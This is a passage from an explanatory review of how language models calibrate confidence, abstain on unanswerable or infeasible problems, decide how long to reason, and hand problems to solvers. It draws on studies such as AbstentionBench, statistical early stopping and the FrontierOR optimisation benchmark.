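where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is *p*, the expected reward is highest when *q* equals *p*, and its value is then *p*². The model therefore gains by stating its confidence accurately, and it still gains by being right more often. At *p* = 0.3, stating 30 per cent gives an expected reward of 0.09, while stating 90 per cent gives −0.27. Rewarding only right answers would give 0.3 in both cases, so the model would have no reason to state its confidence accurately.

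Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, object that such methods require extra time and text and often end in a warning that the user can't act on. But an application can act on a calibrated probability, for instance by withholding every answer whose probability falls below a threshold based on how much harm an error would do.

Their own method trains a model to compare two attempts at the same mathematics problem and decide which reasoning is more trustworthy. The pairs include cases where a small model was right and a larger one wrong, so always trusting the larger model does not work. A strong teacher model judged each pair eight times, and the researchers kept the pair only if at least five judgements agreed. The model trained on about 70,000 comparisons before the usual training in mathematics.

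For a model with 14 billion parameters, this raised average mathematics accuracy by 2.2 points over the usual training alone. It also raised abstention performance by 5.6 points of F1, a measure that combines precision (the share of abstentions that were appropriate) with recall (the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained). After the usual training alone, and with no instruction to abstain, the model's precision was 93 per cent but its recall was only 45 per cent.

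The gain suggests some transfer to unfamiliar tasks, because the training comparisons were all about mathematics, while the abstention test, AbstentionBench, also covers medicine, geography and everyday searches. But the training task was easier than real use in one respect, because the model saw the correct answer while it compared the two attempts.

The results for a 32-billion-parameter model were less clear. With an instruction to abstain when appropriate, recall was 63.7 per cent after pairwise training and 56.0 per cent after standard supervised training, but precision was about one point lower after pairwise training. The pairwise-trained model abstained on 33.7 per cent of all questions, compared with 29.3 per cent after standard training, and most of the additional abstentions were on questions it should not have answered. Without the instruction, pairwise training gave only 0.9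 points higher recall, so much of its benefit at that size depended on the prompt.

### Answers that cost too much to compute

The tests differ in which reasons for abstaining they cover, and none of them covers answers that cost too much to compute.

| Test | Missing knowledge | No answer | Too costly to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, used by Kalai and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| AbstentionBench | Partly | Yes | No |
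| Search questions of Xie and colleagues | Partly | Yes | No |
| Flawed mathematics of Liu and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Documents used by Nguyen and colleagues | Yes | Partly | No |
| Preference problems of Hosseini and colleagues | No | Yes | No |

The preference problems come closest to testing whether a model recognises that it has failed to find an answer. They can be too large for a model to solve in its own text, but the researchers scored only the model's answer on whether a solution existed.

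Theory gives some reason to expect language models to make errors on problems they cannot feasibly solve. Kalai and colleagues (2025) discuss a request to decrypt a message, where "I don't know" is a valid response. If a model cannot tell right decryptions from wrong ones with any feasible amount of computation, it has a high error rate when classifying them, and this puts a high lower bound on its rate of false output after pretraining.

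Search problems also make it easy to mistake a failed search for proof that no solution exists, as DeepSeek R1 often did in the satisfiability experiments of Hazra and colleagues. Suppose half of a set of problems have exactly one solution and the rest have none. A search that covers 60 per cent of the possibilities will miss the solution in 40 per cent of the solvable problems. If it finds nothing, the chance that a solution exists is (0.5 × 0.4)/(0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5), or about 29 per cent. A model that then reports that there is no solution will be wrong that often, but it can always truthfully report that it searched part of the space and found none.

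An experimenter could test whether a language model says when it cannot answer by giving it satisfiability problems too large for it to search fully. The experimenter would plant a solution in some problems and use an outside solver to prove that others have none. The model could give a solution, claim that none exists, or report that it could not decide. Right-or-wrong grading would treat the last response as a failure. A better grader would give it more credit than a false claim of impossibility, and would also check whether the model chose it more often as the search became harder.

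## Deciding how long to compute and when to use a solver

Before abstaining, a system that has not found an answer can keep computing, switch to another method, or hand the problem to a different program. Each option takes time or money, and it is often unclear beforehand which will succeed. Choosing among them is called metareasoning. Much of the theory comes from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who published their main work on it in 1991.

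### The value of a computation

Russell and Wefald treated a computation as an action with a cost. *Learning to select computations* (2017) summarises their definition of a computation's value as the expected improvement in the resulting decision minus the cost of computing. Suppose the delivery firm has a plan worth 10, and further search has a 30 per cent chance of finding one worth 14 and otherwise leaves the firm with its current plan. The expected gain is 0.3 × (14 − 10) = 1.2. If the search costs 1, its net value is 0.2 and the firm should search, but if it costs 1.5, its net value is −0.3 and the firm should use the plan it has.

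*Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999), a summary of a chapter by Russell and Wefald, says computing is pointless when the time it takes outweighs the gain or when no possible result would change the decision. Suppose a firm has one plan worth 10 and a second worth either 2 or 9, with equal probability. Calculating which would remove one bit of uncertainty, but the firm would choose the first plan either way, so the calculation has no value even before counting the time it takes. Suppose a third plan has a 5 per cent chance of being worth 14 and is otherwise worth nothing. Checking it removes only 0.29 bits of uncertainty on average but has an expected gain of 0.2. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) shows that the most informative computation is also the most valuable under log loss, which penalises a forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. For decisions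 in general, the two can differ, as they do in this example.

A computation can also be valuable because of what it makes possible later. Suppose the search for the better plan has two stages that cost 0.5 each. The first stage never produces a plan, but half the time it shows that the second would be useless. The other half of the time, the second stage has a 0.6 probability of finding the better plan, for a gain of 4. The expected gain is 0.5 × 0.6 × 4 = 1.2 and the expected cost is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so starting the search has a net value of 0.45. A planner that counts only the immediate effect of the first stage assigns it a net value of −0.5 and never starts the search.

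### The cost of deciding

To avoid this mistake, a planner would have to consider whole sequences of computations, including what it would do after each possible result, which is itself a search problem. According to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), optimal metareasoning is intractable, partly because it is a harder computational problem than optimal reasoning. A planner could try to calculate how much metareasoning is worth doing, but that calculation also takes time, so the planner would have to decide how long to spend on it, and so on without end.

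In practice, many systems look only one computation ahead, which works fairly well despite the two-stage example. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* cites work by Hay and others in which such methods did better at approximate planning than methods without metareasoning.

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian proposed bounded optimality as a different way to stop the regress. It is one of four standards of rationality they distinguish. A perfectly rational agent always takes the best action immediately, which is impossible if choosing takes time. A calculatively rational agent eventually finds the action that would have been best when it started thinking, but such a chess program might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. An agent with metalevel rationality chooses the best combination of computation and action for each decision, which leads to the regress.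 A bounded-optimal agent runs the program that does best on its hardware in its environment.

The fourth standard applies to the program as a whole, so the program does not have to check whether each computation is worthwhile as it runs. A designer can compare stopping rules in advance and install the best one. This comparison is done once and serves every decision the program makes. Russell and Subramanian show how to construct such programs for a simple class of machines, using an automated mail-sorting facility as their example.

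However, moving the metareasoning to design time makes it vulnerable to distribution shift, because the best program for one environment may be a poor one for another. For example, a three-second limit on the route planner may be ideal for last year's rounds but far too short for a new city.

### Algorithms that can stop at any time

Deciding when to stop is easier if a program always has an answer ready. An anytime algorithm produces a usable result early and improves it for as long as it runs. Chess programs do this by searching one move ahead, then two, then three, and when time runs out they play the best move found so far. If each extra move of depth triples the work, all the shallower searches together add only about half as much work as the deepest one.

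A planner with an anytime algorithm can compare the value of the next improvement with the cost of waiting for it. Suppose each kilometre costs the firm 1, each minute of delay costs 5, and past runs show the following average progress.

| Minutes of search | Tour length (km) | Saved in the last minute (km) | Net gain from that minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 330 | – | – |
| 2 | 312 | 18 | 13 |
| 3 | 305 | 7 | 2 |
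| 4 | 303 | 2 | −3 |
| 5 | 302 | 1 | −4 |

The firm should stop after three minutes, assuming that improvements keep getting smaller. If the planner often made no progress for several minutes and then found a much better route, three minutes would be too short. The table also shows averages over familiar rounds, so it may be wrong for an individual round or an unfamiliar kind of round.

### Predicting which solver will be fastest

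Two good solvers for an NP-complete problem can take very different times on the same instance, so choosing between them can matter more than deciding how long to run either one. SATzilla, a system developed at the University of British Columbia in the 2000s, chooses a solver for each satisfiability problem. It calculates features of the formula, such as the number of variables, the ratio of clauses to variables, statistics of the graph that links variables to clauses, and the progress that solvers make in very short test runs. It learns to predict each solver's running time from these features by training on formulas that every solver has already run on. Given a new formula, it runs the solver with the shortest predicted time.

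The model predicts the logarithm of the running time, because times range from fractions of a second to hours. If the predicted base-10 logarithms are 3.2 for one solver and 1.5 for another, the predicted times are about 1,600 seconds and 32 seconds. Choosing the solver with the shorter predicted time is right as long as that solver is actually faster, even if both predictions are far off. Calculating the features also takes time, so it has to take much less time than solving the formula.

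Such a model can make mistakes on unfamiliar formulas, as any model can on unfamiliar inputs. The ratio of clauses to variables predicts difficulty very well in random 3SAT but may barely predict it in a formula that describes a computer chip, and a model trained only on random formulas has no data on the difference. The worst mistake is to choose a local search method such as Focused Metropolis Search for a formula with no solution, because it would run until something stopped it.

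Alternating between two solvers, with equal time for each, limits the damage from a wrong choice because it never takes more than about twice as long as running the faster one alone. If the chosen solver would take 1,600 seconds and the other 32, alternating finishes in about 64. With *k* solvers, the limit is *k* times the fastest solver's time, and it holds for every instance. A sensible compromise is to run only the predicted best solver when the instance's features resemble the training data, and to alternate when they don't or when that solver has run for several times its predicted time.

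### Stopping a chain of thought

A reasoning model similarly either stops or continues after each token. It usually has no explicit rule for when to stop, and it may generate thousands of tokens on a question with no answer. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) added an external stopping rule in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*. They compared chains of thought on intact school mathematics problems with chains on versions that lacked necessary information, and collected 102 phrases that indicated uncertainty, such as "without the details". A program counts these phrases as the model writes and stops the model when there are too many.

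What counts as too many depends on how often the phrases appear when the model works on intact problems. One of the rules treats the phrases as random arrivals with an average gap of μ tokens and a standard deviation of σ. After *t* tokens with *N* phrases, it calculates

*Z* = (*N* − *t*/μ) / √(*t*σ²/μ³)

which has roughly a standard normal distribution if the problem is intact and *t* is large. Suppose μ and σ are both 400. After 2,000 tokens, the expected number of phrases is 5, with a standard deviation of 2.2. If the model has written 12, *Z* is 3.1. The rule checks every 250 tokens, and each check is another chance of a false alarm, so the threshold has to be higher than for a single test. For 16 checks and an overall false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, it is about 2.7, and the rule stops the model.

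The other rule uses conformal prediction. For each intact calibration problem, it records the highest density of uncertainty phrases at any checkpoint. With 99 calibration problems and a limit of 5 per cent, the threshold is the 95th smallest of these values. Because each value is a maximum over all checkpoints, repeated checking needs no further correction. As with other conformal methods, the guarantee weakens under distribution shift.

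Xie and colleagues also tested the rules on other distributions. They set the thresholds on grade-school problems, then tested the rules on four sets of mathematics problems with 12 reasoning models. The table compares the density rule with a simple limit on length.

| Test set | Length limit: intact problems stopped (%) | Length limit: flawed problems stopped (%) | Density rule: intact problems stopped (%) | Density rule: flawed problems stopped (%) | Tokens the density rule saved on flawed problems (%) |
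|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-MC | 4.5 | 32.2 | 5.4 | 70.9 | 63.3 |
| UMWP | 0.6 | 8.6 | 5.5 | 48.7 | 41.1 |
| MiP | 20.7 | 61.5 | 3.2 | 73.4 | 68.2 |
| MMLU (mathematics) | 12.9 | 39.9 | 2.6 | 75.3 | 69.8 |

Only GSM-MC contains the same kind of problem as the calibration set. Intact problems in MiP and MMLU need longer chains of thought, so the length limit cut off many of those chains. The density rule stopped fewer flawed problems in UMWP, largely because many chains there ended before the first check at 250 tokens.

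The same shift caused even more trouble for a linear probe of the kind Liu and colleagues used to detect unanswerable questions. With Qwen3-14B, the probe wrongly stopped about 40 per cent of intact problems in MiP and MMLU, compared with about 6 per cent for the density rule, although the probe also detected more of the flawed problems. MiP is a small set, but the MMLU result is similar. A signal from inside the network can evidently be accurate on familiar questions but unreliable on others.

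These rules detect missing information. They would probably not stop a model searching for the shortest route through thousands of stops, because that problem includes all the necessary information and gives the model no reason to write "without the details". A program that reads only the chain of thought also cannot detect a flaw that doesn't show up there. Xie and colleagues estimate that their rules catch 82 to 85 per cent as many flawed problems as a classifier trained on examples of the flaws.

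### Matching the length to the problem

A controller could also choose how much computation to use before the model starts. Chuprov, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the goal as minimising

average of [loss + α × cost of the chosen setting] + β × overhead of the controller

where α and β determine how much computation counts relative to errors. Without the last term, a controller could appear to save computation by doing a great deal of its own.

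Suppose a model has a short setting that uses 1 unit of compute and a long one that uses 10, an error counts as a loss of 1, and α is 0.01. Four in five problems are easy, and the model gets 95 per cent of them right on the short setting and 96 per cent on the long one. It gets 20 per cent of the hard problems right on the short setting and 70 per cent on the long one.

| Policy | Errors (%) | Computation cost (α × cost) | Total |
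|---|---|---|---|
| Always short | 20.0 | 0.010 | 0.210 |
| Always long | 9.2 | 0.100 | 0.192 |
| Short for easy problems, long for hard ones | 10.0 | 0.028 | 0.128 |

The controller is worth having if its overhead is below 0.064. If it misclassifies half the hard problems as easy, the total rises to 0.169 and the overhead must be below 0.023. If it misclassifies all of them, the result is the same as always choosing the short setting, and the firm would do better always using the long setting without a controller. A controller trained on familiar problems is most likely to make this error when a hard problem is worded like an easy one.

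A model learns a similar trade-off when it is trained to use fewer tokens on problems it can solve briefly. If training gives a large reward for a right answer and a small penalty for each token, longer reasoning raises the expected reward only when it makes a right answer sufficiently more likely. This training shares a weakness with Russell and Subramanian's bounded-optimal programs, because the model learns the trade-off for the problems in its training data, and that trade-off may not suit other problems.

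### When longer reasoning goes with worse answers

Xie and colleagues cite several studies in which longer chains of thought sometimes went with wrong or uncertain answers. This does not show that the extra reasoning caused the errors, because hard problems lead to both long chains and mistakes. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens on easy problems and gets 95 per cent right, but writes 10,000 on hard ones and gets 40 per cent right. If it would have got only 10 per cent of the hard problems right with 1,000 tokens, the extra reasoning helped, even though its long answers are less accurate than its short ones.

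A fair test gives the same problems to the same model with different token limits. Such tests by Kirichenko and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues suggest that longer chains of reasoning help the model with questions that have an answer but make it less likely to abstain on questions that have none. Applying one limit to every question would therefore also remove reasoning that the model needs.

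Longer reasoning could plausibly also harm answers to solvable problems. A model may abandon a right answer, or an early mistake may influence later steps. If a model changes 5 per cent of its wrong answers to right ones during another 1,000 tokens, and 2 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones, its accuracy rises only while it is below 5/(5 + 2), or 71 per cent. A model that started at 90 per cent would get worse. The best length therefore depends on how likely the current answer is to be right, which a well-calibrated model could estimate.

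The reasoning models in the Apple puzzle study wrote less as the puzzles became too large for them. In one respect, that is what good metareasoning would produce. Effort should rise with difficulty and then fall, because more computation helps little on an easy problem, a lot on a moderately hard one, and little again on a problem the model has almost no chance of solving.

But a model that stops because it recognises that a problem is hopeless should abstain, give a partial result or suggest another method, rather than present a wrong solution as the answer. In the puzzle study, the simulator often found illegal or wrong moves, which suggests that most of the decline did not come from models deciding to give up. The model that described the pattern for the Tower of Hanoi and said it would not write out every move showed stronger signs of self-knowledge, though it may only have been imitating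 how people abbreviate long lists.

An experimenter could test whether a model stopped reasoning too early by making it continue past the point where it would have stopped. A substantial rise in accuracy would show that it had. If accuracy stayed near zero, stopping was the right choice, though the model may have made it by accident. Evidence of self-knowledge would be stronger if the model also gave a low probability of success before it began and accepted offers to hand over the same puzzles on which its reasoning got shorter.

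### Translating a problem for a solver

Instead of searching for a solution itself, a language model can translate the problem into a form that a solver accepts. Suppose a user wants to colour a map of four regions with three colours. The translation has 12 true-or-false variables, such as "region 1 is red". Four clauses require each region to have at least one colour, and each border adds three clauses that prevent the two regions from both being red, both green or both blue. With five borders, the formula has 19 clauses. A solver returns an assignment that satisfies them all or proves that there is none, and a short program can check a proposed colouring against the original map.

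This arrangement uses the language model to read the request, which it does well, and leaves the search to a program that makes no random slips. The weak point is the translation. If the model leaves out a border, the solver may give two neighbouring regions the same colour, and the checker will detect the error. If the model adds a border that isn't on the map, the formula treats all four regions as touching one another and has no solution. The solver's proof of this is correct, but the real map can still be coloured, and the checker can't detect the error because it has no colouring to test.

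A constraint added by mistake is also hard to detect in an optimisation problem, because the solver still returns a valid plan that is worse than necessary. A checker therefore makes a solution much more trustworthy than a claim that nothing better exists. Comparing independent translations from several models is a partial safeguard, though the models may all misread the same ambiguous sentence.

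### Writing algorithms for industrial problems

Even a perfectly translated problem may require more computation than the solver can handle. The benchmark *FrontierOR* (2026) tests whether language models can write programs that handle large problems. Its 180 tasks come from published papers on operations research, the study of routing, scheduling and similar decisions. The median task has about 40,000 variables and 18,000 constraints, and the largest have around 100 million variables. Each model reads a description in ordinary language and writes a Python program, which may call Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver. The program runs on one processor core for up to an hour.

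For comparison, the researchers gave each problem directly to Gurobi in a formulation that experts had checked. The table shows how often the models' programs ran without error on a tiny instance and how well they did on five large instances of each task.

| Model | Ran on the tiny instance (%) | Valid solution on large instances (%) | Also within 1% of Gurobi's solution (%) | Also at least as fast (%) |
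|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 99 | 69 | 60 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99 | 58 | 44 | 30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 | 46 | 42 | 26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93 | 34 | 29 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 28 | 22 | 16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81 | 9 | 8 | 4 |

The drop from the first column to the second does not isolate the effect of instance size, because the researchers did not test a program on the large instances if it ran on a tiny one but gave an invalid solution. The benchmark has no sizes in between, so it does not show at what size programs start to fail. The most common errors were missing or wrong constraints and output in the wrong format. Only a small share were failures of the search itself. Sayeedi and colleagues found much the same with smaller problems in their paired benchmark.

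Five strong models attempted 50 tasks with and without the mathematical formulation added to the description, which tested how much translating words into formulas mattered. With the formulation, the average share of valid solutions fell from 49 to 46 per cent, and the share within 1 per cent of Gurobi's rose from 40 to 41 per cent. Claude Fable 5 gained 10 points on the second measure, but three of the other models did no better or got worse. Translation was therefore not the main obstacle for most of these models, which also had to choose an algorithm and implement it correctly.

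On a harder subset of 50 tasks, all the models produced fewer valid solutions, but Claude Fable 5 matched Gurobi on both quality and speed in 51 per cent of cases, compared with 39 per cent overall. Gurobi nearly always ran close to its time limit on these tasks, which made it easier to beat. Claude Fable 5's share fell to 20 per cent when it was compared instead with the researchers' own versions of the specialised algorithms from the original papers. Relying entirely on a general solver may therefore be the wrong choice for large problems with a special structure, and the stronger models more often wrote local searches or hybrid methods instead.

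Feedback from a checker helped considerably. Three systems repeatedly revised the best model's programs for the hard subset. For each task, they tested up to 20 candidates on one large instance and received a score for each candidate. The final programs were then tested on four other instances of the same task.

| System | Success on the instance used for revision (%) | Success on the other instances (%) |
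|---|---|---|
| Original program | 50 | 51 |
| OpenEvolve | 96 | 76 |
| EoH | 94 | 76 |
| CORAL | 98 | 78 |

A program succeeds if it finds a solution within 1 per cent of Gurobi's in no more time than Gurobi takes. The gain on the other instances is large, and for CORAL, which some of the benchmark's creators also developed, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 14 to about 40 points. But about 20 points of success did not carry over, even to other instances of the same problem, and each system made the program worse on 7 to 10 of the 50 tasks. A program tuned to one instance can rely on peculiarities of that instance, much as a classifier can rely on a shortcut. Testing candidates on several varied instances would probably reduce this, but it would take more computation.

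### What approximate answers give up

Gurobi often ran out of time too. On 52 per cent of the large instances, it had a valid solution after an hour but no proof that the solution was the best. It could still report a gap, which limits how far the solution can be from the best one. If a solver has found a 300-kilometre route and proved that no route is shorter than 270 kilometres, the gap is 10 per cent. In *FrontierOR* the median gap for the unfinished instances was 24.3 per cent. With that gap, if the solver has found a 300-kilometre route, the shortest could be anywhere from 227 to 300 kilometres. A solution "within 1 per cent of Gurobi" may therefore be close to the best or far from it.

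Some fast methods guarantee in advance that their answer will be no more than a fixed multiple worse than the best one. For a round trip, a program can quickly find the shortest network of roads that connects all the stops. This network is no longer than the shortest round trip, because removing one leg from the round trip leaves a network that still connects all the stops. Driving along every road in the network once in each direction is therefore at most twice as long as the shortest round trip. Skipping stops that the driver has already visited does not make the route longer if a direct journey is never longer than a detour. Without that condition, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any fixed multiple of the shortest length unless P equals NP.

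A heuristic is a rule of thumb that often works well but usually comes with no guarantee. Learned route planners and Focused Metropolis Search are both heuristics. A delivery route that is 3 per cent too long may be acceptable, whereas a nearly correct answer to a satisfiability problem can be useless. A random assignment satisfies seven-eighths of the clauses in a 3SAT formula on average, but if the clauses are safety requirements for a railway timetable, violating even one may be unacceptable.

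Johnson and colleagues argue that simple heuristics sometimes outperform analytic optimisation on unfamiliar problems, because they use only the most relevant information and so are less prone to overfitting. Johnson and colleagues also cite work that questions this. For example, a route optimised to the minute for last year's traffic may do worse this year than one that avoids the city centre. Giving up the exact optimum loses little in that case, because it was optimal for last year's traffic and not this year's.

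### The case for machine metacognition

Each method so far covers one decision, such as when to stop or which solver to call. Johnson and colleagues propose a layer of metacognition that manages all of a system's strategies. It would obtain the information a strategy needs, choose between strategies that give conflicting advice, and check whether the result is plausible. For the route planner, that could mean requesting a missing distance, choosing between an exact solver and a heuristic, and rejecting a route that visits a stop twice.

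Johnson and colleagues see only rudimentary forms of this in present language models. The models can sort mathematics problems by the procedure needed to solve them, and on easier problems they can judge whether a step went in the right direction. They still struggle to judge their own capabilities and the strength of their evidence. Johnson and colleagues suggest training a model first to recognise which strategy a situation calls for and then to carry it out. They also suggest checkpoints at which a system pauses if its confidence falls below a threshold learned from validation data, then tries again or seeks outside verification. They describe their architectural ideas as speculative and report no tests of them. The experiment with Liu and colleagues' probe suggests that a threshold learned on familiar problems may fail on unfamiliar ones, where the system most needs it.

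Chuprov and colleagues argue on more economic grounds that systems should monitor themselves so they can use computation where it does the most good. One of the three objections they answer is that computing power will keep getting cheaper, so careful allocation will stop mattering. They reply that judging uncertainty improves robustness at any scale, and that saving resources has economic and environmental benefits. Computational explosion is another reason allocation will still matter, because faster hardware only slightly increases the size of the problems an exhaustive search can handle.

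Another objection is that a system can generate many answers and use a checker to pick the best. Chuprov and colleagues reply that this takes a lot of computation and is often too slow for real-time use. That is true for a car at a junction, but the objection is strong for problems whose solutions are quick to check. The revision systems in *FrontierOR* improved a lot this way. The last objection is that current systems already manage their resources, using methods that go by other names. Chuprov and colleagues largely accept this and argue for a common theory to replace the separate methods.

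Their own evidence comes from federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. In the case study, 20 participants trained a classifier of retinal scans, and four of them deliberately flipped all their labels. The researchers compared six methods for combining the participants' updates. Methods that failed to exclude the bad updates ended with higher losses, and one that adjusted its filtering over time improved fastest. This shows that filtering out bad contributions helps, but filtering is very different from deciding how much to compute. The case study does not measure whether a controller saves more computation than it uses, although that is the central claim behind the proposed formula.

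Chuprov and colleagues also acknowledge that metacognition can fail. A monitor may be wrong about when the main system is wrong, and even an accurate one can reduce overall performance if the system has no good way to correct the errors it finds. Suppose a classifier is 90 per cent accurate, and a monitor flags 100 of every 1,000 answers, 60 of them wrong. If the system replaces each flagged answer with another label that is right 30 per cent of the time, about 30 of the 100 will be right, down from 40. If a person who is right 95 per cent of the time handles them instead, about 95 will be right. The monitor is equally accurate in both cases, so its accuracy alone does not determine whether it improves the system.
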